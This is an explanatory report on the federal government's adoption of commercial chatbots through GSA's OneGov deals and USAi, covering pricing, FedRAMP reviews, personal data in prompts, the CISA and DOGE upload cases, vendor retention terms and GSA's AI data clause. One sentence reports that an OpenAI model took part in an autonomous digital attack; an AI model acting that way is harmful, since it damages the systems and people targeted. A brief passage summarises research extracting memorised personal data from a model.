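# Security and privacy concerns over the rapid federal adoption of commercial chatbots

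## How GSA brought commercial chatbots into federal agencies

Since August 2025, employees across the United States government have been able to use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and other commercial chatbots at work, under agreements that at first cost an agency a dollar or less. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that write text in reply to a prompt (whatever the user types or uploads). Supporters expect faster paperwork and better public services. Critics worry that staff will paste sensitive records or people's personal details into private companies' systems. They also fear that false answers will end up in official work and that agencies lack the people to catch them.

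The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from and runs technology services that they share. Its main purchasing tool is the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of commercial products with pre-negotiated prices and terms. An agency that buys AI outside the schedule ordinarily spends months negotiating its own terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). In April 2025, GSA added OneGov, a programme of government-wide agreements directly with technology companies.

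### Two routes to a model

An agency can buy its own subscription through OneGov. If it orders ChatGPT Enterprise, for example, which is the version OpenAI sells to organisations, its staff log in to a product that OpenAI runs. The vendor's systems, or those of a cloud company hosting the model, hold their prompts and the answers. The agency's control over that material therefore depends on its contract and settings, including vendors' promises not to train models on it and, since October 2026, a GSA clause on government data.

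The other route is USAi, a platform that GSA itself runs and that offers several companies' models in one place. GSA launched it in August 2025 as a free, cloud-based service where agencies could chat, generate code, summarise documents and compare models before buying any. GSA stands between the employee and the model company here, and it supplies agencies with dashboards of their usage. It did not specify in its launch announcement who stores the prompts. GSA now charges a platform fee plus "passthrough usage costs", as Bracken (2026) reported in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*, which suggests that prompts still go to metered commercial models behind the government's front door. (The Maryland firm (US)AI, whose own OneGov contract is the subject of Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, is a separate business.)

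### From a dollar to a meter

GSA first tried a chatbot on its own staff, giving them access to the in-house GSAi in March 2025. On 5 August it added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the schedule. The promotional offers followed within weeks, and in September xAI offered Grok at the lowest price and for the longest term.

| Chatbot | First OneGov offer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency for a year, August 2025 | 50% off metered use, 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028 |
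| Claude | $1 per agency for up to a year, 12 August 2025 | Extension to 31 October 2026, then 40% off metered use |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency, August 2025 | Two extensions, the latest to 28 February 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency, 25 September 2025 | First offer still running, to March 2027 |

OpenAI's September 2026 agreement set the pattern for pricing after the promotional offers. Agencies pay by the token, a fragment of text used as a billing unit, with no minimum order. Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that OpenAI also waived a monthly fee of $15 per user. Google has so far extended its promotional price instead. Its Gemini offer expired on a Sunday in November, and GSA posted the extension the following Tuesday, according to Will (2026) in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

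A GSA official said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. That figure counts everyone with access, whether or not they use the tools. The same article reports that OpenAI said it had over a million users across federal, state and local government.

The same article explains why the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University is wary of the low prices. She argues that staff build their work around a tool during the cheap year, so by renewal the agency would have to undo months of habit to leave. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote in March 2026. The renewals only partly support her prediction. The $1 price has ended for ChatGPT and Claude, but both vendors still discount heavily and neither requires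 a minimum spend. Metered billing also makes the bill hard for agencies to forecast. Wilkinson (2026) noted in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that the analyst firm Gartner had made this point about such pricing in general.

### Claude's removal and return

Anthropic's place in the programme nearly ended in February 2026, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products but gave agencies already using them six months to phase them out, according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). The same day GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and the schedule.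 GSA's acquisition commissioner said the OneGov deal was terminated, Axios reported in *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

The removal lasted about a month. A federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and GSA then withdrew its announcement and restored Anthropic's earlier status. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled the government's measures unlawful. She barred the agencies named in Anthropic's lawsuit from enforcing the president's order, as eNCA reported in *US court rules Pentagon ban of Anthropic unlawful*.

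GSA first extended its OneGov deal for Claude by one month. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gives the price as $1 per user, whereas GSA had announced $1 per agency the year before. On 27 October, GSA and Anthropic replaced the deal with a 40% discount that also covers state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that use of Claude across federal civilian agencies grew about twentyfold in a year.

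The Pentagon is the exception. Emil Michael, a senior official there, wrote in early September that Anthropic "is still a designated supply chain risk". Lawyers told FedScoop that he probably meant a designation under a different statute, which Anthropic is challenging before the federal appeals court in Washington (Alder, 2026, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*). Civilian agencies kept buying, including the Federal Communications Commission, which signed orders for Claude in May and July.

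### What a FedRAMP authorisation covers

A place on the schedule sets a product's price and terms but does not establish that the product is safe enough for government data. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) handles that assessment, so that dozens of agencies do not each have to examine the same cloud service from scratch.

On FedRAMP's traditional path, the vendor first works out how much damage a breach could do, which determines whether it must meet the Low, Moderate or High security level. It then puts in place the controls for that level, drawn from a catalogue maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These cover matters such as who can log in, how the service encrypts data, which events it logs and what the vendor does after an intrusion. An independent assessor tests the controls and records the gaps, and federal officials review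 the resulting package and decide whether they can accept the remaining risk. Once authorised, the vendor must keep scanning for weaknesses and reporting them. None of these steps tests whether a chatbot's answers are true. A newer track, FedRAMP 20x, aims to automate much of the process and give the private sector a larger part in it.

Before an agency runs a system with its data, one of its officials, typically the chief information officer, must sign an authorisation to operate. A FedRAMP authorisation gives that official a reviewed package to rely on, which other agencies can reuse, but the official still has to sign. An agency may also sign before FedRAMP has finished. That decision applies only to that agency, although another agency may reuse the paperwork.

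When GSA's dollar deals appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did not yet have FedRAMP authorisations of their own, according to FedScoop's *The government wants to fast-track security reviews for AI companies*. They relied partly on Microsoft and Amazon, whose clouds were already authorised. That probably explains why GSA could write in the same month that Claude for Government "supports FedRAMP High workloads". FedScoop did not list Google, which had an established government cloud business, among the companies without authorisation.

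Buying ChatGPT Enterprise before authorising it did not by itself expose any data. An OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop that an agency needs an authorisation before it can put federal information into the product. But the nearly free price lasted twelve months, so every month an agency spent on security review was a month of use lost at that price. GSA meanwhile discussed moving AI companies up the FedRAMP queue, and it was open to sharing its own ChatGPT authorisation package with other agencies. Sharing the package reduces duplicate work, but a flaw that GSA's reviewers miss could pass into many agencies at once.

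The position has since improved, unevenly:

- ChatGPT Enterprise had FedRAMP authorisation by August 2026.
- Claude for Government became generally available at the High level on 30 September 2026. Claude Enterprise, which GSA had included in the dollar deal of August 2025, was still in process for Moderate in late October 2026, more than fourteen months later.
- Google's current offer includes cloud products with High authorisation.
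- Grok came with what GSA called an "upgrade path" to subscriptions aligned with FedRAMP and Defense Department requirements. The 42-cent product was evidently not that version.

New models can reach agencies under an existing authorisation. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to agencies in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already authorised. Only weeks earlier, one of OpenAI's advanced models had taken part in an autonomous digital attack. The 2025 Claude agreement also promised continuous updates as new models came out. The arrangement is sensible because the login system, encryption and logs stay the same when the model changes, and a fresh review each time would leave agencies on outdated models. But a new model can behave quite differently from its predecessor, and authorising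 the service around it shows little about that behaviour. Authorisation at the Defense Department's higher levels is narrower in at least one case, since it covers only selected Claude models on Amazon's government cloud.

### The evidence of haste

In August 2025 Wired published an account of the procurement that drew on internal emails and on people inside the process. According to Wired's sources, xAI was due to receive a deal like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the plan collapsed after its chatbot, Grok, began producing antisemitic posts. FedScoop relayed their account in *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. It also confirmed that GSA and xAI had met on 4 June, and found an xAI service agreement on the website of Carahsoft, a reseller of technology to government, in a file with the wording "GSA Approved 6.26.25". Carahsoft's reference to xAI's federal contract later disappeared.

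The paperwork was well advanced before Grok's failure became public in July. This could mean that GSA pursued the purchase before completing its checks, or that the checks worked, since GSA left Grok out of the August launch while its safety team tested the models. The anonymous accounts are not enough to establish which interpretation is right. GSA signed the 42-cent agreement with xAI about six weeks after Wired's report.

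Ask Sage, a small Virginia company, sells its own AI platform to government and so had a commercial stake in the outcome. On 15 August 2025 it filed protests with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that hears disputes over federal contracts, against the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements. It later protested the Google deal too. *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (Washington Technology, 2025) lists the company's objections. Ask Sage alleged that the products failed federal security requirements, and that GSA had broken pricing rules and avoided competition. It also objected to the risk of vendor lock-in and to what it saw as a departure from GSA's own OneGov strategy.

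The company's chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, said the $1 price covered only the user interface and that agencies would have to pay regular fees for the secure models. He accused GSA of "making it look like it is the federal version of the models", as Washington Technology reported in *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). His claim is hard to reconcile with the Claude deal, which included Claude for Government, but it fits the later Grok offer fairly well.

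GAO dismissed the protests without ruling on these allegations, so its decisions neither support them nor clear GSA. It dismissed the ChatGPT protest on 18 December 2025 because GSA had only modified an existing schedule contract with Carahsoft, and GAO does not review contract administration (*Ask Sage, Inc*, 2025). It dismissed the Claude protest in the same way. GAO also found that Ask Sage was not an "interested party" because it had not bid for the Carahsoft contract, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025).

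GSA did not comment on the protests when Ask Sage filed them. It gave its fullest response about speed in a statement to FedScoop that same month. GSA said it was moving "quickly, but deliberately" and that every evaluation followed rigorous protocols for data security and accuracy. It also said that it applied the same due diligence to every company, and that the pace of approvals depended on its own standards and each provider's readiness. The delay to Grok lends this account some support. But the dates for ChatGPT and Claude show that GSA was willing to sell products before FedRAMP had authorized them.

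### The case against and the case for speed

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called for a pause when USAi launched. Its *New Federal AI Platform Risks Corporate Capture* described the $1 price as a way to make federal staff dependent on the largest companies and to shut out smaller ones. The group doubted GSA's privacy assurances, pointed to a recent breach of federal court data, and warned against involving largely untested systems in decisions on loans, Medicare or Social Security. It wanted enforceable guardrails before any expansion. Public Citizen conflated USAi, which was free to agencies, with the $1 offers, which were separate contracts, but its worry about dependence applies to both.

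GSA responds that slow adoption has drawbacks too. According to Bracken, Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, told a webinar in October 2026 that agencies left to themselves solve the same problems "over and over" in separate pilots, and that piecemeal adoption of cloud computing took decades. A long trial can be out of date before it ends because the models change so fast. GSA also argues that a single buyer bargains better than dozens, and credits its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings. It published no baseline with that figure, and the saving on a one-dollar product depends almost entirely on the list price used for comparison.

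## Sensitive and personal information in federal prompts

FedRAMP reviewers do not control what employees put into a chatbot. Pasting is the simplest way for protected information to get in. When a caseworker pastes a citizen's email into the chat window and asks for a polite reply, the sender's name, address and complaint go with it. Uploading a file can send much more, since a spreadsheet may have columns that the employee never looked at. Agencies can also connect other systems to a model, and software then sends it records without anyone typing a prompt. GSA (2026) gives Databricks, a data-analysis platform, as an example in the June 2026 privacy impact assessment of its own use of USAi, and leaves each connected system to a separate privacy review.

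### Which rules apply

What an employee may put into a chatbot, and what follows from a mistake, depends on the kind of information.

| Kind of information | What it is | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Classified | Material whose release could damage national security | Executive Order 13526, which confines it to approved people and systems |
| "For official use only" | Unclassified material that an agency wants to keep from the public | Agency policy, and a government-wide programme for controlled unclassified information that dates from 2010 |
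| Personally identifiable information (PII) | Information that can distinguish or trace a person, alone or combined with other data | Privacy Act of 1974, E-Government Act of 2002 and White House guidance |

FedRAMP authorises services for unclassified information only, so an employee who pastes a secret cable into an ordinary agency chatbot breaks the rules, whatever the vendor has promised in its contract. The "for official use only" marking is a weaker restriction than classification, and the consequences of ignoring it vary by agency. Both kinds of document can contain personally identifiable information (PII), even if they name no one, because a job title, a small town and an illness may be enough to identify someone.

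The E-Government Act and the Privacy Act mostly require agencies to assess and disclose what they do with personally identifiable information (PII), according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The E-Government Act requires an agency to assess the privacy risks of a system that handles PII before building or buying it. The Privacy Act requires an agency to publish a notice when it sets up certain files on people. Neither law flatly forbids employees to use PII in a chatbot, and GAO considers parts of both laws inadequate for the way agencies now handle data.

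The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets AI policy for agencies, told agencies to write their own rules on acceptable use of generative AI but did not specify which known privacy risks those rules should address. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared OMB's guidance with ten challenges raised by a panel of experts and found that it gave direction on two: workforce skills and scaling up AI systems with privacy protections. OMB did not comment on GAO's draft report.

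### Personal details in USAi prompts

GSA does not intend USAi to collect PII but expects that it will collect some. Its AI Oversight Committee has approved general tasks such as drafting correspondence and summarising documents, and GSA calls incidental PII a "reasonably foreseen byproduct" of that work. The prompts and answers go to AI companies for processing, under contracts that restrict what the companies may do with them.

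GSA lists "oversharing in prompts" among the main risks, meaning that users may enter more personally identifiable information than the task needs. It also expects some users to treat a chat as informal and ignore the data rules, and others to grow careless over time.

The safeguards are less convincing because most of them depend on employees remembering the rules when they paste text. New users receive guidance before they get access, and all staff take annual privacy training. Users must acknowledge rules of behaviour, and the application displays a reminder not to submit unnecessary sensitive information. The committee reviews proposed uses that involve significant PII, but it approves types of task and never sees the particular letter an employee pastes. GSA's security staff watch for unusual activity, but the agency lists no filter that would stop a Social Security number before it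 reached the model.

Reminders and training may well be enough to protect an email address in a routine letter, but they are weak protection for a medical file. The assessment covers only GSA's employees and contractors, whose work mostly involves buildings and contracts. Staff at an agency that pays benefits would have the same habits but handle much more sensitive records.

### The Privacy Act notice

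GSA concluded that the system needs no Privacy Act notice because staff do not "regularly" retrieve PII by a personal identifier. The argument rests on the act's definition of a system of records as a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name, or by a number or other identifier assigned to that person. Personnel files that an office looks up by employee name meet the definition, but a box of letters filed by date does not, even if the letters are sensitive. In *Henke v. Department of Commerce* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency must retrieve records by name in practice, not merely be able to do so.

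An agency that keeps a system of records must tell the public what information the system holds and how the agency uses it. The agency must generally let people see and correct their own records, and it needs their consent to disclose those records unless an exception applies.

If a landlord writes to GSA about late rent and an employee pastes the letter into USAi, the landlord will probably never know. GSA says individuals receive notice, but the training, reminders and rules it lists are for users. For everyone else, it relies on existing privacy notices and agency policy. The landlord cannot see the pasted copy, because users can view only what they entered themselves. The landlord also cannot have the copy corrected. To address errors, GSA says staff must correct official data in the original system.

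If the employee took the letter from a file that is itself a system of records, the act still restricts disclosure from that file. But an agency may share such records for any "routine use" it has described in a published notice. Experts on GAO's panel warned that agencies could rely on this exception to make very broad use of personal data in AI.

GSA's legal reasoning probably holds for the landlord, as long as nobody at GSA makes a practice of searching prompts by name. It is weaker for GSA's own employees. USAi keeps a chat history for each user, and administrators can produce reports on a user's logins, usage and feedback, as well as troubleshooting logs tied to specific users. To report on one employee's usage, they would presumably have to look up that employee. Yet GSA writes that the system "does not maintain records about individuals".

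GSA could reply that administrators can produce such a report but rarely do, and *Henke* would support that argument. However, GSA gives no figures on how often they do. An existing notice for login records might also cover some of this material, although GSA cites none.

Even where GSA is right, the test gives an odd result, because it depends on how an agency looks up information and not on how sensitive that information is. Congress wrote it in 1974 for files kept under people's names. It covers a plain staff list that an office searches by name but could exclude a chatbot log full of medical details.

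### The CISA uploads

In summer 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uploaded government contracting documents to the consumer version of ChatGPT. CISA defends federal civilian networks against hackers. None of the documents was classified, but they were marked "for official use only". Politico first reported the uploads on 27 January 2026, citing four officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department. TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) summarizes their account and the agency's response.

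DHS blocked ChatGPT for most of its staff at the time. Three of the officials said Gottumukkala had asked for special permission to use it soon after he arrived in May. Security sensors flagged the uploads in August, several times in the first week alone. Senior DHS officials then began reviewing whether the uploads had harmed government security or broken department policy, and Gottumukkala met with them to go over what he had uploaded, according to two officials. The alerts evidently did not stop the files from reaching OpenAI.

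CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, replied that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that his use was "short-term and limited". She said he last used it in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception granted to some employees. That date is hard to reconcile with alerts in August, unless the alerts came weeks after the uploads or one of the accounts has the dates wrong. In the statement as TechRepublic quotes it, she does not deny that he uploaded the documents.

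Grassley (2026), the Republican senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, sent Gottumukkala eight questions on 5 February. He asked for copies of the uploaded documents, the records behind the exception and an unredacted copy of the DHS review. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files, and if not, why not. Public Citizen's *CISA Leadership’s ChatGPT Security Lapse Demands Public Hearing* called for a public hearing in Congress.

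Grassley set a deadline of 19 February, and no public reply has surfaced. It is still unclear how many documents Gottumukkala uploaded, what was in them and what the "DHS controls" were. DHS policy calls for investigating the cause and effect of such an exposure and deciding on discipline, which can range from retraining to the loss of a security clearance. The outcome of the review is not publicly known.

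If the officials' account is right, authorising people to use a tool does little to stop them from oversharing. Gottumukkala had authorisation, and he ran the agency expected to know most about this kind of risk. GSA relies on training and reminders for USAi, but these are unlikely to work better on an ordinary employee in a hurry.

The case also partly supports the argument for commercial chatbots in government. Staff who cannot get a good tool at work may look for one elsewhere, and the consumer version of ChatGPT has weaker data terms than the enterprise version that GSA began offering that August. But DHS already had an approved in-house chatbot, DHSChat, which keeps what users type inside federal networks, and Gottumukkala asked for ChatGPT anyway. People will probably stick to an approved tool only if it is about as good as the consumer product, though one official's behaviour cannot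 show how many others would switch.

### DOGE and the letters from Congress

Lawmakers had raised the alarm about AI and government data before GSA signed any of its dollar deals. On 16 April 2025 the Office of Representative Beyer (2025) issued a letter from 48 House Democrats to the head of OMB about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation that Elon Musk then led. They cited press reports that DOGE staff had:

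- fed Education Department data into an AI system, including PII on people who manage grants and internal financial data
- used AI at the Office of Personnel Management to analyse emails in which federal employees described their week's work
- used an assistant built on Grok-2, a model from Musk's company xAI, that a DOGE staffer hosted on his own website

The letter also objected to GSAi, GSA's in-house chatbot, over reports that DOGE meant to use it to analyse contract data from across the government. The members feared that private companies would train models on federal data and that Musk's businesses would profit from it. They warned that sharing data outside federal systems or properly vetted contracts might break the Privacy Act and other laws. They asked OMB to stop any use of AI that lacked FedRAMP or equivalent approval, and to explain who could see the information staff submitted.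 The letter raised serious questions but contained no independent evidence that the reports were true.

The Washington Post's report about the Education Department is still unconfirmed. According to MeriTalk, the Post reported that DOGE used AI software through Microsoft's Azure cloud. If so, the data may have been better protected than in a consumer chatbot, depending on who held the account and on what terms.

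GAO later spent 18 months auditing DOGE's access to data at six agencies but could not settle the matter. Bracken (2026) reported in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* that two of the six DOGE team members at Education had access to its systems. The department did not tell GAO how much access they had, and it disputed a report that a team member could see PII in one system. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer GAO's requests for information about access. Their failure to respond is a failure of oversight, but it is not evidence that anyone put personal data into a chatbot.

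Court testimony has established that Justin Fox, who had joined DOGE through a job at GSA, used ChatGPT on agency data in March 2025 while looking for grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities. He submitted short grant descriptions from the agency's spreadsheet and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026). The American Council of Learned Societies (2026), a plaintiff in the case, counts 1,162 descriptions in the exhibits it published. The agency's acting chairman testified that he did not know Fox had used ChatGPT.

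The privacy harm was probably small, because the descriptions summarised scholarly projects, such as a history of plastics in American cities. The episode matters more because it shows how little control the agency had. Fox ran the agency's records through a commercial chatbot about five months before GSA's ChatGPT deal, and the official in charge of the agency did not know. The episode also answers one of the House members' questions, whether DOGE had used AI to recommend federal funding decisions.

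In a case that did not involve AI, GAO found that a DOGE employee with access to Treasury payment systems did not always follow IT security rules. GAO attributed this partly to missing security controls at the bureau that runs those systems.

A second letter, which the Office of Senator Schatz (2025) published on 22 July 2025, concerned a planned website called AI.gov. According to press reports, the site would include a chat assistant, connections to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and a console for tracking agencies' use. USAi, which GSA opened the following month, closely matches that description. The lawmakers worried that exposed Social Security, passport or Medicare numbers could lead to identity theft or the loss of benefits, and that people who feared exposure would stop seeking government services, but they did not allege a leak. They asked GSA and DOGE how they would protect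 privacy, train staff and avoid dependence on a vendor after a free trial. In its 2026 assessment, GSA answered part of the privacy question, but only for its own workforce.

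## What vendors may keep and train on

Once an employee has pasted a record into a chatbot, the vendor's terms determine what happens to it. The promise vendors advertise most, not to train models on a customer's data, removes only part of the risk.

While learning to predict the next word, a model may memorise some of its training text. A person who later types the right opening can get the model to produce the rest. Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, even though each passage appeared in just one training document. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses.

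Even if a vendor never trains on stored prompts, hackers can steal them, vendor staff can read them, and a court can demand them.

Vendors also hold records of how customers use a chatbot, such as which features they prefer and which tasks they abandon. Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, calls these records "data dust". A vendor that keeps its promise not to train on agency data could still notice a burst of activity at one agency and work out what it is planning.

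### What the vendors promise

When OpenAI announced its $1 offer in August 2025, it said that it did not train on business data from ChatGPT Enterprise and would not train on federal users' data either. Anthropic, Google and xAI had similar limits in their 2025 terms for organisations. Tillipman noted in Lawfare in March 2026 that most major providers accept some version of this limit.

The vendors' 2025 enterprise terms differed more on storage and staff access:

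- OpenAI let a customer's administrators decide how long ChatGPT Enterprise kept chats. It removed deleted chats within 30 days unless the law required otherwise, and authorised employees could open chats to resolve incidents or meet legal duties.
- Anthropic could keep prompts and answers for up to two years if its systems flagged a breach of its usage policy, and its staff could review them to enforce that policy.
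- Google promised users of Workspace, its office software, that nobody outside their organisation would review their Gemini chats without permission.
- xAI kept prompts sent through its programming interface for 30 days, in case it needed to check them for abuse.

Consumers had weaker protection. OpenAI trained on their chats unless they opted out. Google let human reviewers read some consumer Gemini chats and kept the reviewed chats for up to three years. In August 2025, the month of its $1 deal with GSA, Anthropic began asking consumers to let it train on their chats, and it kept the chats of those who agreed for up to five years. It exempted business and government customers, but the change shows how quickly a vendor can rewrite its own terms, so an agency is safer with a contract that the vendor cannot change alone.

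With USAi, GSA also keeps copies. It keeps raw prompts and answers for 30 days, and redacted ones for analytics and product improvement. The short period limits how much raw text a hacker could steal. Redaction helps less when a document is sensitive for reasons other than personal details, since removing the names from a budget estimate still leaves the figures. How long the model companies keep their own copies depends on GSA's contracts with them, not on GSA's 30-day period.

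### A court order against deletion

A lawsuit tested OpenAI's deletion promise in 2025. The New York Times had sued the company for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. On 13 May, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve answers it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete.

The order covered the free, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT, as well as ChatGPT Team, which OpenAI sold to smaller organisations, and most use through its programming interface. ChatGPT Enterprise was exempt, as were customers with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. OpenAI said the judge had clarified at a hearing on 27 May that Enterprise was exempt.

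OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the chats it had already saved. In January 2026, a district judge upheld a separate order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million consumer chats with identifying details removed.

Federal users of ChatGPT Enterprise were exempt from the preservation order because of the judge's decision. Their contracts would not have protected them, since OpenAI's enterprise terms already allowed longer storage where the law required it. Customers with a "store nothing" agreement were better protected because OpenAI had no old chats of theirs to preserve. The acting CISA director used consumer ChatGPT in summer 2025, while the order was in effect, so deleting those chats would probably not have removed them from OpenAI's systems.

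### What the GSA AI clause protects

The GSA AI clause replaces some of these voluntary promises with contractual duties. GSA defines government data as what the government submits to a model and what the model produces. In the March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), this included prompts, uploaded documents, logs, metadata, and anonymised and synthetic data. The draft excluded technical data such as processing times only if they contained no government data or "government usage context".

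GSA did not define that phrase in either the March or the June draft, which mattered because the vendor first decides what it covers. If a vendor classed a log as purely technical, many of the protections no longer applied. Tillipman proposed three questions to settle such cases. Does the record exist because the government used the system under the contract? Does it reveal how the government works? Even if no single record reveals this, would many together support a material inference about the government's nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods?

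The law firm Wiley's summary, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, shows that GSA's final definition closely follows her test. A record qualifies if it exists because of the government's use and either reveals how the government works or could be used, alone or with other records, to infer it. For example, a daily token count for one procurement office might show that it was preparing a large purchase, while a yearly count for the whole government probably reveals nothing.

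Under the March draft, vendors could use government data only to perform the contract, to provide support and maintenance, or for other purposes the contracting officer had authorised in writing. GSA expressly banned using the data to train or improve models, or to guide marketing, sales and business strategy. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that in June GSA added bans on selling the data and on passing it to unauthorised parties. The reported changes since June concern other matters.

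The clause overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service, including terms that an employee accepts by clicking a button. Without it, a vendor could undo a promise in the contract by later updating its website. A critic quoted by FedScoop in March called the draft's version of this rule "jaw-dropping".

### From the March draft to the final text

GSA narrowed the clause twice, partly to meet industry's objections.

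| Subject | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | All AI systems | Large language models, except where their role is incidental | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Access to data | Human review only where strictly necessary, with logs open to the government | Automated processing, with controls to stop staff from viewing data | Hosting, support, security and similar firms may have access only as far as necessary |
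| 72-hour notice | Confirmed or suspected security incidents | Any known breach of the clause by a supplier | Material violations of the clause |
| Suppliers | The main contractor answers for them | Separate duties for four roles, such as developer and operator | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Allowed in part, subject to tests of foreign control | Exemption from those tests for fully open models and open-source components |

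The March draft would also have let the government use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose", which was close to the wording at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In June GSA limited the licence to the work described in the contract. The Professional Services Council, a trade group for government contractors, welcomed that change but still thought the duties on suppliers were unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download (PSC, 2026).

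The June draft drew more than 75 comments, and much of the argument was about who should be responsible for a model that someone else built. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes opposite complaints from two companies. Palantir, which runs other firms' models on its own platform, objected to being responsible for models it did not control and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The chipmaker Nvidia objected to putting duties on publishers of open models who might never receive any government data.

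GSA responded by attaching the duties to the data, so a subcontractor is now bound by them if it handles government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the model. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, points out that this is close to what Nvidia asked for. The rule seems sensible for privacy, because a developer that published its model and never sees a prompt has no government data to leak.

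Staff access was a harder problem because the June draft called for systems that process data "without human content review", and vendors use human review to investigate abuse. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government, told GSA that contractors could not prevent commercial providers from conducting such reviews. In the final text, GSA allows hosting, support, security and maintenance firms access "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. That is more workable, but the vendor will usually be the first to decide what is necessary.

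The notice rule also became weaker in one respect. In June a contractor had to report any known breach of the clause by a supplier within 72 hours, but now the breach has to be material, so a contractor could reasonably conclude that it need not report a minor one. Contractors must still use "best efforts" to investigate their subcontractors before and during the work, and show compliance through subcontract terms, written attestations and records of their checks.

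### Which agreements the clause covers

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its regulations that it can apply without finishing a formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to Will, contracting officers may add it to existing contracts but do not have to. GSA also planned to include it in an update of the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November. Existing contractors normally must accept such an update as a contract modification.

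The clause therefore does not automatically cover the OneGov deals. The Carahsoft contract behind the original ChatGPT deal, for example, predates the clause. GSA and Anthropic announced their new Claude agreement eight days after the clause took effect, Wilkinson reported, but that agreement may only set a new price under an existing contract. Neither GSA nor the vendors have published a list of covered agreements, so an agency would have to look for the clause in the contract behind its own order.

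Data protection may also depend on the particular order. GSA's March draft allowed an agency and a vendor to revise the data rules for an order by mutual agreement, so two agencies using the same chatbot could have had different protection.

### One memo under three sets of terms

Suppose an official planning to replace an agency's case-management software pastes an unpublished memo into ChatGPT and asks for a summary. The memo contains the budget ceiling, the planned tender date and the current supplier's faults. Privacy law hardly applies because the memo names no private citizen, but a bidder who saw the ceiling could use it to set a price.

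| What OpenAI may do | Consumer version, 2025 terms | Enterprise version, 2025 terms | GSA AI clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the memo | Yes, unless she has opted out | Not by default | No |
| Store it | Until she deletes it, then normally up to 30 days | For the period the agency sets, then normally up to 30 days | Only as the contract permits |
| Let staff read it | Yes, for purposes including abuse checks and model improvement | For incidents, abuse checks and legal duties | Only as far as the contract work requires |
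| Learn from records of her use | Yes | Often, under typical commercial terms | Not if they reveal how the government works |

The enterprise version removes most of the training risk, so the clause mainly adds protection for the records around the memo. For example, it forbids the vendor's sales team from using a sudden run of questions from the office about case-management software to prepare a pitch before rivals know that a tender is coming. Both GSA drafts also required vendors to delete government data when the contract ended and to certify the deletion in writing.

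The limits are less clear when a vendor's engineers learn something general from government work. They might notice that officials give up on long summaries, and then redesign the summary tool for every customer. The June draft clearly prohibited using the officials' abandoned chats to improve the commercial product. The harder case for Tillipman was a broad design lesson that no longer contains any government information and that other customers' behaviour would also support. GSA had not settled when using such a lesson stops counting as using government data.

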